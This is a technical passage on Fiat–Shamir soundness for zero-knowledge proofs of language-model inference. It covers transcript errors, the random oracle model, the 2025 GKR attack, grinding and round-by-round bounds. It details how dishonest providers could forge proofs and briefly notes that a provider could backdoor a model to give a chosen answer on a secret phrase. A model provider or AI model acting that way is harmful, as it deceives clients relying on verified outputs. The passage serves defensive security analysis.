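Correcting the program doesn't reveal whether anyone exploited the error. Forged proofs look the same as honest ones, as Dao and colleagues found for both cryptocurrencies. A client therefore has to treat every proof from the faulty version as unverified, including those it accepted years earlier. If the provider kept the prompts and outputs, it can prove them again. It can also keep its weight commitment, unless the commitment depends on a setup proof with the same error. FlashProve-Next's commitment depends on a setup proof in which a hash selects the columns to check.

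The response to a transcript error discovered in Solana's proof program in 2025 included disabling the affected function as well as patching it. Cantina's *The 2026 guide to securing ZKPs* recommends that anyone who runs a verifier keep such a switch ready. For inference, clients need a list of the protocol versions they still accept, and the hash has to include the version number so that a provider can't relabel an old proof.

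### Transcript libraries and specifications

A transcript library handles encoding and labels, so developers don't have to write that code. Merlin is a well-known example, but Dao and colleagues point out that it doesn't detect missing or duplicated inputs or enforce their order. They designed Decree, which requires the developer to declare all inputs and challenges first and reports an error if one is missing. Decree helps catch accidental omissions in the code, but it gives no warning if the developer forgets to declare the output.

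Another approach, which Halo2 uses, is to make the proof file and the transcript a single object. The program automatically absorbs each message when the prover adds it to the proof and again when the verifier reads it. This protects the prover's messages, but the statement usually reaches the verifier separately, so it can still be left out of the hash. Binius64 was designed around the transcript and still failed to hash its public inputs.

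Someone therefore has to write down what each challenge depends on. Cantina advises auditors to list all the challenges and trace each one back to every value that should have influenced it. A specification can list these dependencies from the start. For the matrix example, it would state that r depends on the whole statement and that β depends on the statement and u. An auditor could then find either of the errors above by comparing those two lines with the code.

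### Tests that corrupt the transcript

Ordinary tests run an honest prover and check that the verifier accepts, so they pass even if the prover and verifier both omit the same value from the transcript. Solberg's tests check that the CPU and GPU versions of the transcript code produce byte-identical proofs. They can find differences between the two versions, but not an omission that both share.

Corrupting one value at a time and checking that the verifier rejects is a poor test for weak Fiat–Shamir, although it does find values that the verifier ignores completely. If the hash omits the output y, replacing y with a random value still makes the algebraic check fail almost every time. The test therefore passes, even though a forger who solves the equation could get a false output accepted. OtterSec makes the same point about fuzzing, which tests a program with random changes to its input.

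A better test compares the challenges themselves. For each value in the statement and each prover message, the tester changes the value, runs the transcript again and confirms that every challenge that should depend on it has changed. In the faulty matrix program, replacing (5, 6) with (6, 4) would leave r at (3, 2), which reveals the error. Checking only that some challenge changes could miss a program that absorbs a value too late, after deriving the challenge that tests it. The tester therefore needs the list of dependencies from the specification. A tiny model is sufficient, since the order of the transcript doesn't depend on the size of the matrices.

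The same test can cover encoding errors. Moving a token from the output to the prompt, or adding a zero to the end of a message, should change the challenges. Adding p to a field element should make the verifier reject the proof. Developers can also keep known attacks as permanent tests, as Solberg does with the forged values that once passed a rounding step.

Trail of Bits recommends publishing test vectors, which are sample inputs together with the correct challenges. A faulty program would produce different challenges and fail the test. Test vectors would eliminate most such errors, but someone first has to write a correct implementation of each proof system, and few systems have detailed enough specifications.

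Formal verification doesn't replace these tests unless it covers the program that builds the transcript. Singh found the errors in LeanMultisig even though its developers had formalised the circuits in Lean.

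## Hashing modelled as a random oracle

The examples so far have treated every hash output as a fresh random number. When a forger changed the output from (5, 6) to (6, 4), the hash gave a new r, and the false claim passed with probability 1/7. But BLAKE3 always returns the same output for the same input, and anyone can read its code, so this probability needs justification. Cryptographers usually justify it by analysing the protocol with an imaginary hash function.

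### The model

Bellare and Rogaway proposed modelling hash functions as random oracles as a general method in *Random Oracles are Practical* (1993). A random oracle is a function H drawn uniformly from all functions with the given input and output lengths. Provers, verifiers and attackers can all learn about H, but only by sending it inputs and receiving the outputs. The oracle amounts to a table that starts empty. When it receives a new input, it records a fresh random string and returns it, and if the same input is sent again, it returns the recorded string.

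An attacker in this model can have unlimited computing power, and only the number of queries it makes is limited. Song's security claim counts only distinct queries to the oracle that produces challenges, because repeating a query returns the same answer. But no real hash function is a random oracle, so protocols that use a real hash function are only heuristically secure, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) puts it.

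Real hash functions also have internal structure. BLAKE3 processes long inputs by applying a small compression function to 64-byte blocks. Even if that function were perfectly random, careless chaining could make the whole hash behave differently from a random oracle. With SHA-256, for example, anyone who knows the hash and length of a secret message can compute the hash of a longer message that begins with it, which would be impossible with a random oracle. The flags in Solberg's transcript prevent this, so by a 2005 result of Coron and colleagues he needs to idealise only the compression function.

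### Three uses of the oracle

Soundness requires unpredictable challenges. Until a provider queries H on a false statement, every challenge is equally likely. H has no code to study, so the provider can improve its chances only by trying another statement or message, which gives it another independent random challenge.

A security proof can also use a record of the attacker's queries to H. Suppose a prover publishes a Merkle root. To open the tree later, it must already have queried H on the two hashes below the root, since the chance of guessing a 256-bit output is 2⁻²⁵⁶. An extractor, the algorithm that recovers the witness in the definition of knowledge soundness, can therefore find the query whose answer was the root. That query's input gives the next two hashes, and the extractor repeats this step down to the leaves. It recovers the whole string before the prover opens anything, then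 decodes it to get the weights.

Collision resistance only prevents the prover from opening a position in two ways. With collision resistance alone, an extractor has to run the prover repeatedly with different challenges and collect the openings to recover the string. According to *State of the Art Report*, Kilian's interactive argument needs only a collision-resistant hash, while the security of its non-interactive version depends on the random oracle model.

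Zero knowledge requires a simulator that can produce convincing proofs without the witness. To do this, the simulator needs to choose H's outputs, and it is allowed to as long as they look random. This is called programming the oracle.

Schnorr's protocol shows how this works in the seven-element group, with g = 16 and X = 24. The simulator doesn't know the exponent w for which X = gʷ. It picks c = 3 and z = 4 at random and computes

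A = g^z / X^c = 25/20 = 23.

It then sets H(X, A) = 3. The check passes because A · X^c = 23 · 20 = 25 modulo 29, which equals g^z. A forger can't do the same because it doesn't control the hash.

The simulator fails if somebody has already queried H at the point it must program. Solberg reserves space in the transcript for a 256-bit random value, so that a future zero-knowledge version of Sable can make such points unpredictable. The current version sets this value to zero.

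| Property | Unpredictable challenges | Reading queries | Programming answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | yes | yes, with Merkle trees | no |
| Knowledge soundness | yes | yes, with Merkle trees | yes, for protocols like Schnorr's |
| Zero knowledge | no | no | yes |

Soundness appears in the second column because we must establish which string a root stands for before we can call a claim about that string false. For Schnorr's protocol, an extractor runs the prover twice with the same A but different programmed challenges. If the answers are z = 4 for c = 3 and z = 1 for c = 5, the extractor computes w = (4 − 1)/(3 − 5) = 2 in F₇.

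Hash-based commitments also rely on the random oracle for hiding, since an attacker who has not queried the exact input learns nothing from the output. Wang applies this argument to the chain of hashes that links NanoZK's layers. It also requires the hidden activations to be hard to guess, but Wang states this only asymptotically and does not say how many guesses an attacker would need.

### A protocol that fails with every real hash

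In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi proved that security with a random oracle doesn't guarantee security with a real hash function. A simplified version of their argument has five steps:

1. In the model, an attacker can learn about H only by querying it.
2. A real hash function has a short program, and the attacker has a copy.
3. A protocol can test for such a program. It accepts a program π from anyone, runs it on its own text and checks whether the result equals H(π).
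4. With a random oracle, each π passes with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, because H(π) is independent of π. With a real hash, the attacker submits the hash function's own program and passes at once.
5. Take a secure signature scheme and change it to accept any signature that comes with a program that passes the test. The scheme is still secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

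The full proof also deals with details such as the running time of π. Its steps are not in serious dispute, but people disagree about whether the result matters in practice, because no sensible engineer would add such a test to a signature scheme.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2003) applied the idea to the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Roughly, their verifier also accepts if the prover's first message commits to a program that outputs the challenge. A live verifier draws the challenge afterwards, so no program can predict it. After the transformation, a hash function computes the challenge, so the prover can commit to that function's program and get any statement accepted. *Fiat-Shamir for Proofs Lacks a Proof* (2022) also describes these protocols as contrived.

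### The 2025 attack on GKR-based arguments

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov present an attack that alters the computation being proved, not the protocol. They apply it to arguments in which the prover commits to a witness and then uses GKR to prove the output of a circuit, which is a computation written as a fixed network of additions and multiplications.

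Suppose a circuit has two outputs, and the prover claims that both are zero. The verifier draws ρ and checks the fingerprint (1 − ρ)y₁ + ρy₂, which should be zero. A malicious circuit computes ρ itself and outputs

(−ρ, 1 − ρ).

The fingerprint is then −(1 − ρ)ρ + ρ(1 − ρ) = 0. For ρ = 3 in F₇, the outputs are (4, 5), and −2 · 4 + 3 · 5 = 7 = 0. The two outputs are never both zero, so the claim is false for every ρ, yet it always passes. The prover can follow the rest of the protocol honestly because the output's fingerprint really is zero.

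In an interactive proof, the verifier draws ρ after the prover has fixed the circuit and its inputs, so the circuit could match ρ only by chance. After the Fiat–Shamir transformation, ρ is a hash of the circuit's description, the input, the claimed output and the commitment to the witness. The circuit can obtain all of these. The claimed output is a constant, the attacker can supply a digest of the finished circuit as part of the input, and the circuit can recompute the commitment from the witness. The circuit can then compute ρ, because evaluating the hash function is an ordinary calculation. The transcript doesn't omit anything, so none of the tests for weak Fiat–Shamir would detect the attack.

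The same method works for any hash function the circuit can evaluate. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that for any circuit and any desired output, an attacker can build a second circuit that computes the same function but for which the verifier accepts a proof of the desired output. Testing the second circuit on inputs therefore can't reveal the attack.

### Could a language model contain the hash?

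There seems to be no published analysis of this attack for inference, so we have to judge its relevance from how it works. The attack works only if the attacker can choose the circuit after learning the hash function.

For an open model, the provider usually doesn't choose the circuit. Solberg's client takes the digest of the architecture and constants from a registry. The Qwen2.5 models also came out in 2024, two years before Sable, so their designers could not have built Sable's challenge function into them. This second argument doesn't apply to a model designed after the proof system.

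The provider of a closed model may choose everything about it, and Song's design hides much of the architecture from the client. Even with a fixed architecture, the provider has a lot of freedom, because the weights determine what the network computes. Exclusive-or, a basic operation in BLAKE3, equals a + b − 2ab for bits a and b, and a transformer's gated layers can compute the product ab by multiplying activations. One BLAKE3 compression requires 112 additions and exclusive-ors in sequence, so a 64-layer model would probably have to spread the calculation over several generated tokens. Nobody appears to have built such a model, but it doesn't seem impossible in principle.

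The harder problem is getting the right input for the hash. In a basic GKR argument, the prover commits only to the witness. Inference provers generally also commit to intermediate values, because they prove rounding and other non-linear steps with lookup tables. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026), for example, combines sumcheck with lookup arguments. If the network calculates with ρ, these intermediate values depend on ρ, and so does the commitment to them, but ρ is itself a hash of that commitment. A provider could guess ρ, run the network, commit to the values and check whether the hash matches. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/|F|, so guessing is no better than ordinary cheating.

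The network can't recompute the commitment either, at least in Sable. The encoding turns each committed value into two four-byte symbols, so eight values fill a 64-byte block for BLAKE3. Solberg's circuit for one compression contains 5,344 committed values, so a computation that hashed its own intermediate values this way would need more than 600 times as many values as it has.

The direct attack therefore seems to fail for provers that commit to the results of non-linear steps before drawing the first challenge. This argument addresses only that attack and does not prove security.

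A provider that controls the weights also has the easier option of training the model to give a chosen answer whenever the prompt contains a secret phrase. The provider could then prove that answer honestly. The 2025 attack's only extra advantage would be that the model itself would behave correctly in every test.

The risk is greater if a provider writes its own inference program and proves it in a zkVM, because the provider then chooses the circuit with few restrictions. The client should therefore insist on a program written by someone else.

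### Repairs and replies

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems that turn a program into a list of equations, called R1CS, and prove that the equations have a solution. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable if the first challenge depends on the program instead of the equations. The attacker prepares a transcript, then writes a program that produces equations to fit it. This resembles solving for the false output (0, 3) once r is known, except that the attacker adjusts the equations.

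Deriving the first challenge from the generated equations repairs this. Fenzi proves that the system is then as sound as the underlying protocol is for equations that don't come from a program. This removes the weakness that the program introduced, but the underlying protocol still depends on the Fiat–Shamir transformation and a real hash function.

Sable's transcript contains a digest of the model configuration and constants, and the verifier's code derives the constraints from that configuration and those constants. Strictly, this means hashing a description of the constraints, which Fenzi warns against. But the attack needs a conversion that is "expressive enough", and a list of layer sizes, shifts and tables is much more limited than a programming language. Adding a digest of the constraints to the transcript would settle the question.

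A verifier could also reject circuits that are deep enough to evaluate the hash function. This is reasonable for a fixed model but unsuitable for proofs that verify other proofs, because their circuits have to evaluate the hash function.

Bruce Schneier replied in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) that the affected cases are still "highly contrived", but that the result makes general security proofs for Fiat–Shamir impossible. The circuits are highly contrived, although the protocol is natural and in use. He is right about proofs that would cover every protocol, which Goldwasser and Kalai had already ruled out, but proofs for particular kinds of protocol are still possible.

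Some researchers now exclude the Fiat–Shamir transformation from their claims. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves an interactive protocol sound and lists Fiat–Shamir among its limitations, citing the 2025 attack.

### Hashes inside circuits

Sable's proofs are large, and checking one for 4,096 tokens takes 19 seconds on one CPU core. Solberg plans to shrink them by recursion. The prover would make a second proof showing that the verifier accepts the first, and the client would receive only the second. The circuit for the second proof contains the first proof's verifier, so it must evaluate the hash function to recompute the challenges and the Merkle paths.

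Verifying one proof inside another requires an assumption beyond the random oracle model. A random oracle has no program, so no circuit can evaluate it. The designer has to replace the oracle in the inner proof with a real hash function and assume that the inner proof is still sound. The analysis of the outer proof can use an oracle again only after this step.

Extraction has the same gap. An extractor can recover the inner proof from the outer one, but to get the witness it also needs the queries the prover made while constructing the inner proof. With a real hash function, the prover runs the code itself, so there are no queries to read. The designer has to assume that an extractor exists anyway.

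Evaluating Merkle paths in a circuit is a smaller concern when the analysis needs only binding. Binding follows from collision resistance, which is a property of a real hash function, so the proof can include the function's code without idealising it.

Recursion also weakens one defence against the 2025 attack, since the outer circuit contains the hash function by design. But that circuit hashes the inner proof's transcript, while the attack requires a circuit that computes the challenge from its own transcript. Someone must still choose a malicious outer circuit for the attack to work, so the client needs a trustworthy source for that circuit as well.

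### BLAKE3 or an algebraic hash

Hash functions like BLAKE3 work on bits, which makes them fast on ordinary processors but slow to prove in a circuit over a finite field. A 32-bit word doesn't fit in Solberg's 31-bit field, so his circuit splits it into four bytes. It proves additions with explicit carries and looks up each exclusive-or in a table of 65,536 entries. One compression has 56 calls to a mixing function, and each call takes a row of 80 values.

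Algebraic hash functions such as Poseidon2 consist of additions and multiplications in a field, so a circuit can evaluate them with far fewer constraints than SHA-256. Wang uses SHA-256, and each hash in the chain would add about 25,000 constraints to his layer circuits, so he instead computes the hashes in ordinary code outside the circuits and passes them in as public inputs. That works for the links between layers, but a recursive circuit has to derive the challenges itself.

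Solberg keeps BLAKE3 everywhere to avoid a second hash assumption. He first reduced the verifier's work on a 4,096-token proof from 17.8 million to 4.2 million compressions. In large batches, each compression takes 1.3 microseconds to prove, so proving all of them would add about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the time the main proof takes. The abstract gives 2.8 microseconds, which would bring the total to about 12 seconds. Neither figure includes the verifier's field arithmetic, for which he hasn't built a circuit yet.

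On these numbers, BLAKE3 seems the better choice for inference. Algebraic hash functions are newer, and attackers can try to solve the same simple equations that make them efficient to prove. They also make the malicious circuit in a GKR attack smaller. An algebraic hash might still be the better choice for a system that makes many small recursive proofs, since hashing would take up a larger share of its work.

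A designer has to trust the circuit that computes a hash as well as the hash function itself. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* treats its hashes as abstract functions and doesn't verify the Poseidon2 circuits that compute them. Solberg tested his BLAKE3 circuit against a reference program and two deliberate forgeries, which is useful evidence but doesn't rule out other errors.

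### Correlation intractability

Soundness doesn't require every property of a random oracle. It requires only that a cheating prover can't find a message whose hash happens to be a favourable challenge. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi gave the general form of this property. A relation R lists pairs of inputs and outputs and is sparse if, for every input, only a negligible share of the outputs belongs to it. A family of hash functions h_k with a random public key k is correlation intractable for R if no efficient attacker who knows k can find an input m with

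(m, h_k(m)) ∈ R.

For the matrix example, R contains every pair of a false statement and a challenge r that lets it pass. With p = 7, each false statement passes for 7 of the 49 challenges, and in a large field the share is negligible. If the hash function is correlation intractable for R, the transformed check is sound without a random oracle.

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi also showed that no family with short keys can be correlation intractable for every sparse relation. The counterexample is again a relation that contains the hash function's own program. But in 2019, Canetti and colleagues and then Peikert and Shiehian constructed families that are correlation intractable for useful classes of relations. These constructions are based on lattice problems, which no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. In 2021, Jawale, Kalai, Khurana and Zhang used this approach to prove the Fiat–Shamir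 transformation sound for GKR, under a strong assumption about a lattice problem.

The result of Jawale and colleagues doesn't contradict the 2025 attack. It uses a specially constructed hash function and concerns GKR without a committed witness, where the statement alone determines whether a claim is true.

This result doesn't cover proofs of inference with short weight commitments. As the opening example of 32 billion weights showed, almost every output is correct for *some* weights that match C. Whether a challenge is favourable depends on which of those weights the provider chooses, so the statement doesn't define a sparse relation. With an open model, the statement can contain the weights themselves, which avoids this problem, but the client then has to process all of them. The lattice-based functions are also much slower than BLAKE3, and a Sable proof needs about half a million challenges.

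### Quantum queries

An attacker who has a hash function's program and a quantum computer can evaluate the function on a superposition of inputs. *The Fiat-Shamir Transformation in a Quantum World* (2013) explains that the random oracle model therefore has to allow queries in superposition too. This version is called the quantum random oracle model.

Two of the three uses become harder to justify when the attacker can make quantum queries. An extractor can't simply record a quantum query, since measuring it can disturb the attacker. Rewinding the attacker to try a second challenge has the same problem. In 2013, this looked like a serious obstacle, and *The Fiat-Shamir Transformation in a Quantum World* presents evidence that security proofs against quantum attackers are hard to find.

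*Quantum Attacks on Classical Proof Systems* (2014) uses an additional oracle to construct a case where the transformed protocol is secure against classical attackers but a quantum attacker breaks it completely. *Fiat-Shamir for Proofs Lacks a Proof* notes that this attack targets the original interactive protocol rather than the transformation. *Security of the Fiat-Shamir Transformation in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* (2019) proves that if a three-message interactive protocol is secure against quantum attackers, the transformation preserves that security up to a polynomial loss.

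Inference proofs have many more than three messages. Chiesa, Manohar and Spooner (2019) showed that hash-based proofs with many rounds can be secure against quantum attackers, using a technique by Zhandry that records quantum queries without noticeably disturbing the attacker. To resist quantum attackers, a proof needs more bits of classical security. If a challenge favours the attacker with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a classical attacker needs about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to find one, but Grover's quantum search needs only about 2⁵⁰ steps. A designer can compensate with larger fields and more queries to the Merkle trees. These changes do not protect NanoZK against quantum attackers, because its polynomial commitments depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

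### Relying on the model

The random oracle model's record supports its use. Attackers have had incentives to break Fiat–Shamir proofs for decades, and the serious known failures in deployed systems came mostly from transcript errors, which make a proof insecure even with a perfect oracle. Analysis in the model catches such errors and gives definite numbers for comparing parameters. The model is also hard to replace. Gentry and Wichs showed in 2011 that standard proof techniques can't base short non-interactive arguments for all of NP (roughly, all statements with an efficiently checkable witness) on any assumption that a simple game can test. A designer who gives up the oracle would probably have to accept another unusually strong assumption.

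The case against modelling BLAKE3 as a random oracle is that the assumption is false for every hash function, and nobody has identified the weaker property of BLAKE3 that Sable actually needs. Matthew Green argues in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that ideal models can give people confidence in completely insecure schemes. Defenders used to reply that only artificial protocols failed, but since 2025 they have had to argue that only artificial computations fail, which offers little reassurance to a verifier who accepts computations from strangers. Green describes the weaknesses as theoretical in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, and so far they are, but attacks on hash functions and protocols tend to improve.

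For inference, the random oracle model is a reasonable basis for the challenges if the client gets the circuit from a trustworthy source and the transcript binds the whole circuit. It is a weaker basis for recursive proofs, where the analysis has to switch between an oracle and a real hash function. In both cases, a figure such as 2⁻¹⁰³ per query measures only the chance of a lucky challenge. It doesn't include the chance that someone exploits the structure of the hash function, which nobody knows how to calculate.

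## How repeated attempts weaken soundness

A prover that computes its own challenges can retry as often as it likes without the verifier seeing the failures. Making Q hash queries raises its chance of success by at most a factor of about Q in some protocols but by a much larger factor in others, even if the interactive versions look equally secure.

### One challenge

Suppose a random challenge lets a false claim pass with probability ε. In the random oracle model, every new hash input gives an independent challenge, so a prover who tries Q inputs succeeds with probability

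1 − (1 − ε)^Q ≤ Qε.

The inequality follows from the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their chances. The events don't have to be independent, so Qε also bounds the success chance of a prover who chooses each input after seeing all the earlier outputs. If a prover publishes a proof without first computing its challenge, the verifier's query gives the prover one more chance, which raises the bound to (Q + 1)ε.

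In the matrix example, r is the hash of the statement. A provider that will accept any false output can get a new r by changing an entry of y. A provider that wants a particular false output has to vary something else, which is easy in a real proof. In Sable, the prover commits to all intermediate values before the first challenge. A cheating prover can change one symbol in the Reed–Solomon encoding of those values, recompute one path of the Merkle tree, and get a new root and a new challenge. The later queries will almost certainly miss that symbol.

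With Solberg's 31-bit prime p, a false output passes the matrix check with probability 1/p, so the provider needs about 2³¹ hashes on average. At a million hashes per second, that takes 36 minutes. If r comes instead from the degree-4 extension field, which has about 2¹²⁴ elements, the provider needs about that many hashes. A billion machines each computing a billion hashes per second would take roughly 650 billion years.

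### Luck in every round

Suppose a protocol has five rounds, and in each round a cheating prover needs a challenge that has probability 2⁻²⁰. Against a live verifier, the prover succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, because a single unlucky challenge ends the attempt.

A prover who computes its own challenges can attack one round at a time. It varies its first message until the hash gives a lucky challenge, which takes about 2²⁰ attempts, and then keeps that message. The first challenge depends only on the statement and the first message, so it stays lucky while the prover varies the second message. After five such searches, the prover has a valid proof of a false statement. The expected total is

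5 · 2²⁰ ≈ 5.2 million hashes,

or about five seconds of work at a million hashes per second. A prover who stops after exactly that many hashes succeeds with probability 56%. Multiplying the interactive error by Q would have suggested a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁸.

Attema, Fehr and Klooß (2023), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)*, give the general formula. If each of μ rounds requires luck with probability 1/N, a prover who spends Q/μ hashes on each round succeeds with probability of about

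(Q/μ)^μ · (1/N)^μ,

provided that N is much larger than Q. The factor (1/N)^μ is the interactive error, so grinding multiplies it by (Q/μ)^μ instead of Q.

A designer who wants to keep all the arithmetic in the 31-bit field can run the matrix check four times in a row, with a new prover message before each check. This gives the same interactive error as one check in the extension field. But a grinding prover can retry each message until its check passes, then move on to the next. Deriving all four challenges from a single hash prevents this, because a single attempt must then pass all four checks.

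| Design | Interactive error | Expected hashes for a grinding prover |
|---|---|---|
| One check, 31-bit field | 2⁻³¹ | 2³¹ |
| Four checks in a row, 31-bit field | 2⁻¹²⁴ | 2³³ |
| Four checks with challenges from one hash, 31-bit field | 2⁻¹²⁴ | 2¹²⁴ |
| One check, degree-4 extension | 2⁻¹²⁴ | 2¹²⁴ |

### Parallel repetition

Parallel repetition runs copies of a protocol side by side, with one hash in every round supplying the challenges for all the copies. The table shows that this works well for a check with a single challenge, but Attema and colleagues proved that it can fail badly for protocols with several rounds.

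In some protocols, such as sumcheck, a cheating prover needs only one lucky challenge, because a false claim that turns into a true one stays true. If such a protocol has five rounds and each gives the prover a 2⁻²⁰ chance of a lucky challenge, the interactive error is about 5 · 2⁻²⁰, or 2⁻¹⁷·⁷. A designer might reduce the interactive error to about 2⁻⁸⁸ by running five copies in parallel and requiring all of them to pass.

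The grinding prover tries to rescue one copy per round. In round 1, all five copies contain a false claim, so each hash rescues one of them with probability of about 5 · 2⁻²⁰. The prover then plays the rescued copy honestly, and no later challenge can hurt it. In round 2 there are four false copies left, then three, and so on. The expected number of hashes is

2²⁰ · (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 2.4 million.

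An interactive error of 2⁻⁸⁸ has turned into about 21 bits of work.

More copies help only slowly. With ten copies, the prover has to rescue two per round, and in the last round both remaining copies must be lucky at once, which takes about 2⁴⁰ hashes. The interactive error would be about 2⁻¹⁷⁷. In general, t copies of a protocol with μ rounds protect against this attack roughly as well as t/μ copies of a single lucky round. Attema and colleagues state the success probability as at least

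½ · Q^μ / μ^(μ+t) · κ^t,

where κ is the interactive error of one copy, as long as Q is not so large that success in a round becomes likely.

The attack also requires the prover to have many different false messages available in each round. Sumcheck provides them, since many wrong polynomials pass the verifier's first test. Attema and colleagues show that the folding technique in Bulletproofs provides them too, and that some lattice-based protocols are open to the attack when repeated in parallel. *A Revision of CROSS Security*, by Battagliola, Longo and colleagues, gives proofs and attacks for digital signature schemes that raise the same question. These include CROSS, a candidate in the search by the American standards institute NIST for signatures that resist quantum computers.

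For inference proofs, the danger is in the proximity test. Nethermind's *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs Part 1* warns of the parallel-repetition attack against proofs built on FRI, a widely used folding test. Repeating only the queries is safe. Sable draws all 153 query positions from the transcript after the folding has ended, so a prover with a bad codeword needs all 153 to miss the errors at once. Repeating the whole test, including the folding challenges, to make up for a small field would be unsafe. Solberg draws those challenges from a field of about 2²⁴⁸ elements and runs the folding once.

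### State-restoration soundness

As the examples suggest, a grinding prover can return to any earlier point in the protocol and ask for a new challenge. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner model this as a game with a live verifier in *Interactive Oracle Proofs*. At any moment, the prover may reset the verifier to any state it has already been in, and the verifier continues from there with fresh randomness. The prover wins if the verifier accepts a false statement before the prover has used b challenges in total. The state-restoration soundness error, s(b), is the largest probability with which any prover can win.

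Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove that if a prover makes at most Q queries to a hash function with λ output bits, the non-interactive proof has a soundness error of at most

s(Q) + 3(Q² + 1)/2^λ.

They also show that this bound is tight up to small factors. Apart from rare accidents with the hash function, grinding therefore only lets a prover return to an earlier step and try again.

For a protocol with k challenges and interactive soundness error σ, Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that s(b) is at most (b choose k) · σ. An interactive prover can simulate the state-restoring prover by guessing in advance which k of its b challenges will end up in the final proof. It takes those k from the real verifier and generates the rest itself. The guess is right with probability 1/(b choose k), so if s(b) exceeded the bound, the interactive prover would succeed with probability greater than σ, which contradicts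 the definition of σ.

For the five-round example, the bound reaches 1 at about 2.7 million challenges. The actual attack needs 5.2 million on average, so the bound is fairly close. The bound is useless for Sable, where a proof for 4,096 tokens draws about 510,000 challenges. If a prover draws twice as many, enough for two complete proofs, the binomial factor is about 2^1,020,000, and no realistic interactive error is small enough to offset it.

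### Round-by-round soundness

Sable can do better because its rounds differ from those in the five-round example. Each challenge is very unlikely to help a cheating prover, so the interactive error is small even if cheating takes only one lucky challenge. Canetti and colleagues defined this property in 2019 as round-by-round soundness.

The definition requires a label for every partial transcript, including the challenges so far. Solberg calls a transcript "doomed" if the prover is bound to fail unless a later challenge rescues it. A protocol has round-by-round soundness error ε if somebody can assign the labels so that

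1. for a false statement, the transcript is doomed before the first challenge
2. if a transcript is doomed, then whatever message the prover sends next, a random challenge rescues it with probability at most ε
3. the verifier rejects every complete transcript that is still doomed.

The labels exist only in the proof of security, so they can be hard to compute and may depend on the secret weights.

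In the matrix example, the provider claims the false output y = (6, 4). The transcript is doomed at the start because y ≠ Wx. After the first challenge r, it is still doomed if r·y differs from r·W·x. For r = (3, 2), these values are 5 and 6, so the transcript is still doomed, but for r = (2, 1), both are 2 and it is no longer doomed.

If r is (3, 2), the provider has to send a false u with u·x = 5, for instance (3, 0). The verifier then uses the second challenge β to compare fingerprints. The true u = (1, 5) has the fingerprint 1 + 5β and the false one has 3 for every β, so the provider escapes detection only if β = 6. At each challenge, a doomed transcript stops being doomed with probability at most 1/7, so the round-by-round error is 1/7. The interactive error is higher, at 1 − (6/7)² or about 27%, because the provider has two chances to escape.

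In the five-round example, the round-by-round error is instead the larger of the two. The interactive error is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but no labelling can give a round-by-round error below 2⁻²⁰. Suppose a labelling did. A fraction 2⁻²⁰ of first-round challenges are lucky, so the labelling would have to leave the transcript doomed after at least one of them. The same is true in each later round, so some complete transcript would contain five lucky challenges and still be labelled doomed. The verifier accepts that transcript, which contradicts the third condition. Round-by-round soundness therefore assigns the protocol 20 bits per query instead of 100, in line with what the grinding attack achieves.

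### From one challenge to Q queries

The bound for a grinding prover now takes five steps.

1. Fix the labels. Each hash query that produces a challenge extends some partial transcript, which is either doomed or not.
2. Consider one new query on a doomed transcript. The random oracle returns a uniformly random challenge, so this query rescues the transcript with probability at most ε. Repeating an old query returns the old challenge and changes nothing.
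3. Add up the chances. By the union bound, the probability that any of the Q queries rescues a doomed transcript is at most Qε.
4. If no query did so, every transcript that the prover has built for a false statement is still doomed, and the verifier rejects it. The verifier may compute a few challenges that the prover never asked for. We can count those queries as part of Q.
5. Add the probability that the hash function itself misbehaves, for example because two inputs have the same output.

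The third step depends only on the number of queries and the largest error of any round, so it still holds if the prover jumps between rounds, returns to old messages, or works on thousands of proofs in turn. In an interactive proof with 510,000 challenges, the chances of escape can add up to 510,000ε. For a grinding prover, there is no such factor on top of Q, because each challenge takes one query and Q already includes those queries.

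The second step assumes that the transcript has a definite label when the challenge arrives. In a hash-based proof, the label depends on the strings committed to by the Merkle roots. The argument recovers these strings from the prover's earlier queries. If two strings had the same root, the label would be undefined.

Q outputs of 256 bits form Q(Q − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the chance of any collision is less than Q²/2²⁵⁷. The prover might also guess an output before asking for it, or compute a transcript's hashes in the wrong order. Sable's transcript prevents out-of-order hashing by absorbing 32 bytes of output after each challenge, so a prover can't ask for a later challenge without knowing the earlier ones.

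The error term of Ben-Sasson and colleagues, 3(Q² + 1)/2^λ, comes from three such accidents of similar size:

- the chain of hashes that links the rounds contains a collision or a guessed value
- the prover asks for a challenge before it has computed the state on which the challenge depends
- an opened Merkle path doesn't match any data in the prover's earlier queries.

### The bound for Sable

Solberg's Theorem 8.4 has exactly this form. It models BLAKE3 as a random oracle and assumes that the commitment is to a valid model, with all weights in range. A prover who makes at most Q queries then gets a false statement accepted with probability at most

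Q · ε + O(Q²/2²⁵⁶), where ε ≤ 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴.

The first term is the chance of a lucky challenge. ε is 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ per query (103.4 bits), which already accounts for the work of solving two hash puzzles during the proof. The second term covers collisions, and the O stands for a constant factor that doesn't depend on Q. This term is negligible in practice, since it is only around 2⁻⁴⁹ at 2¹⁰³·⁴ queries, where the first term reaches 1 and the theorem no longer gives any guarantee.

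The first term covers only evaluations of the transcript hash, because only these can produce a lucky challenge. The second term also covers the hashes in the Merkle trees, since collisions can occur there too. The second term is so small that a designer can safely overestimate it by counting every BLAKE3 call the prover makes.

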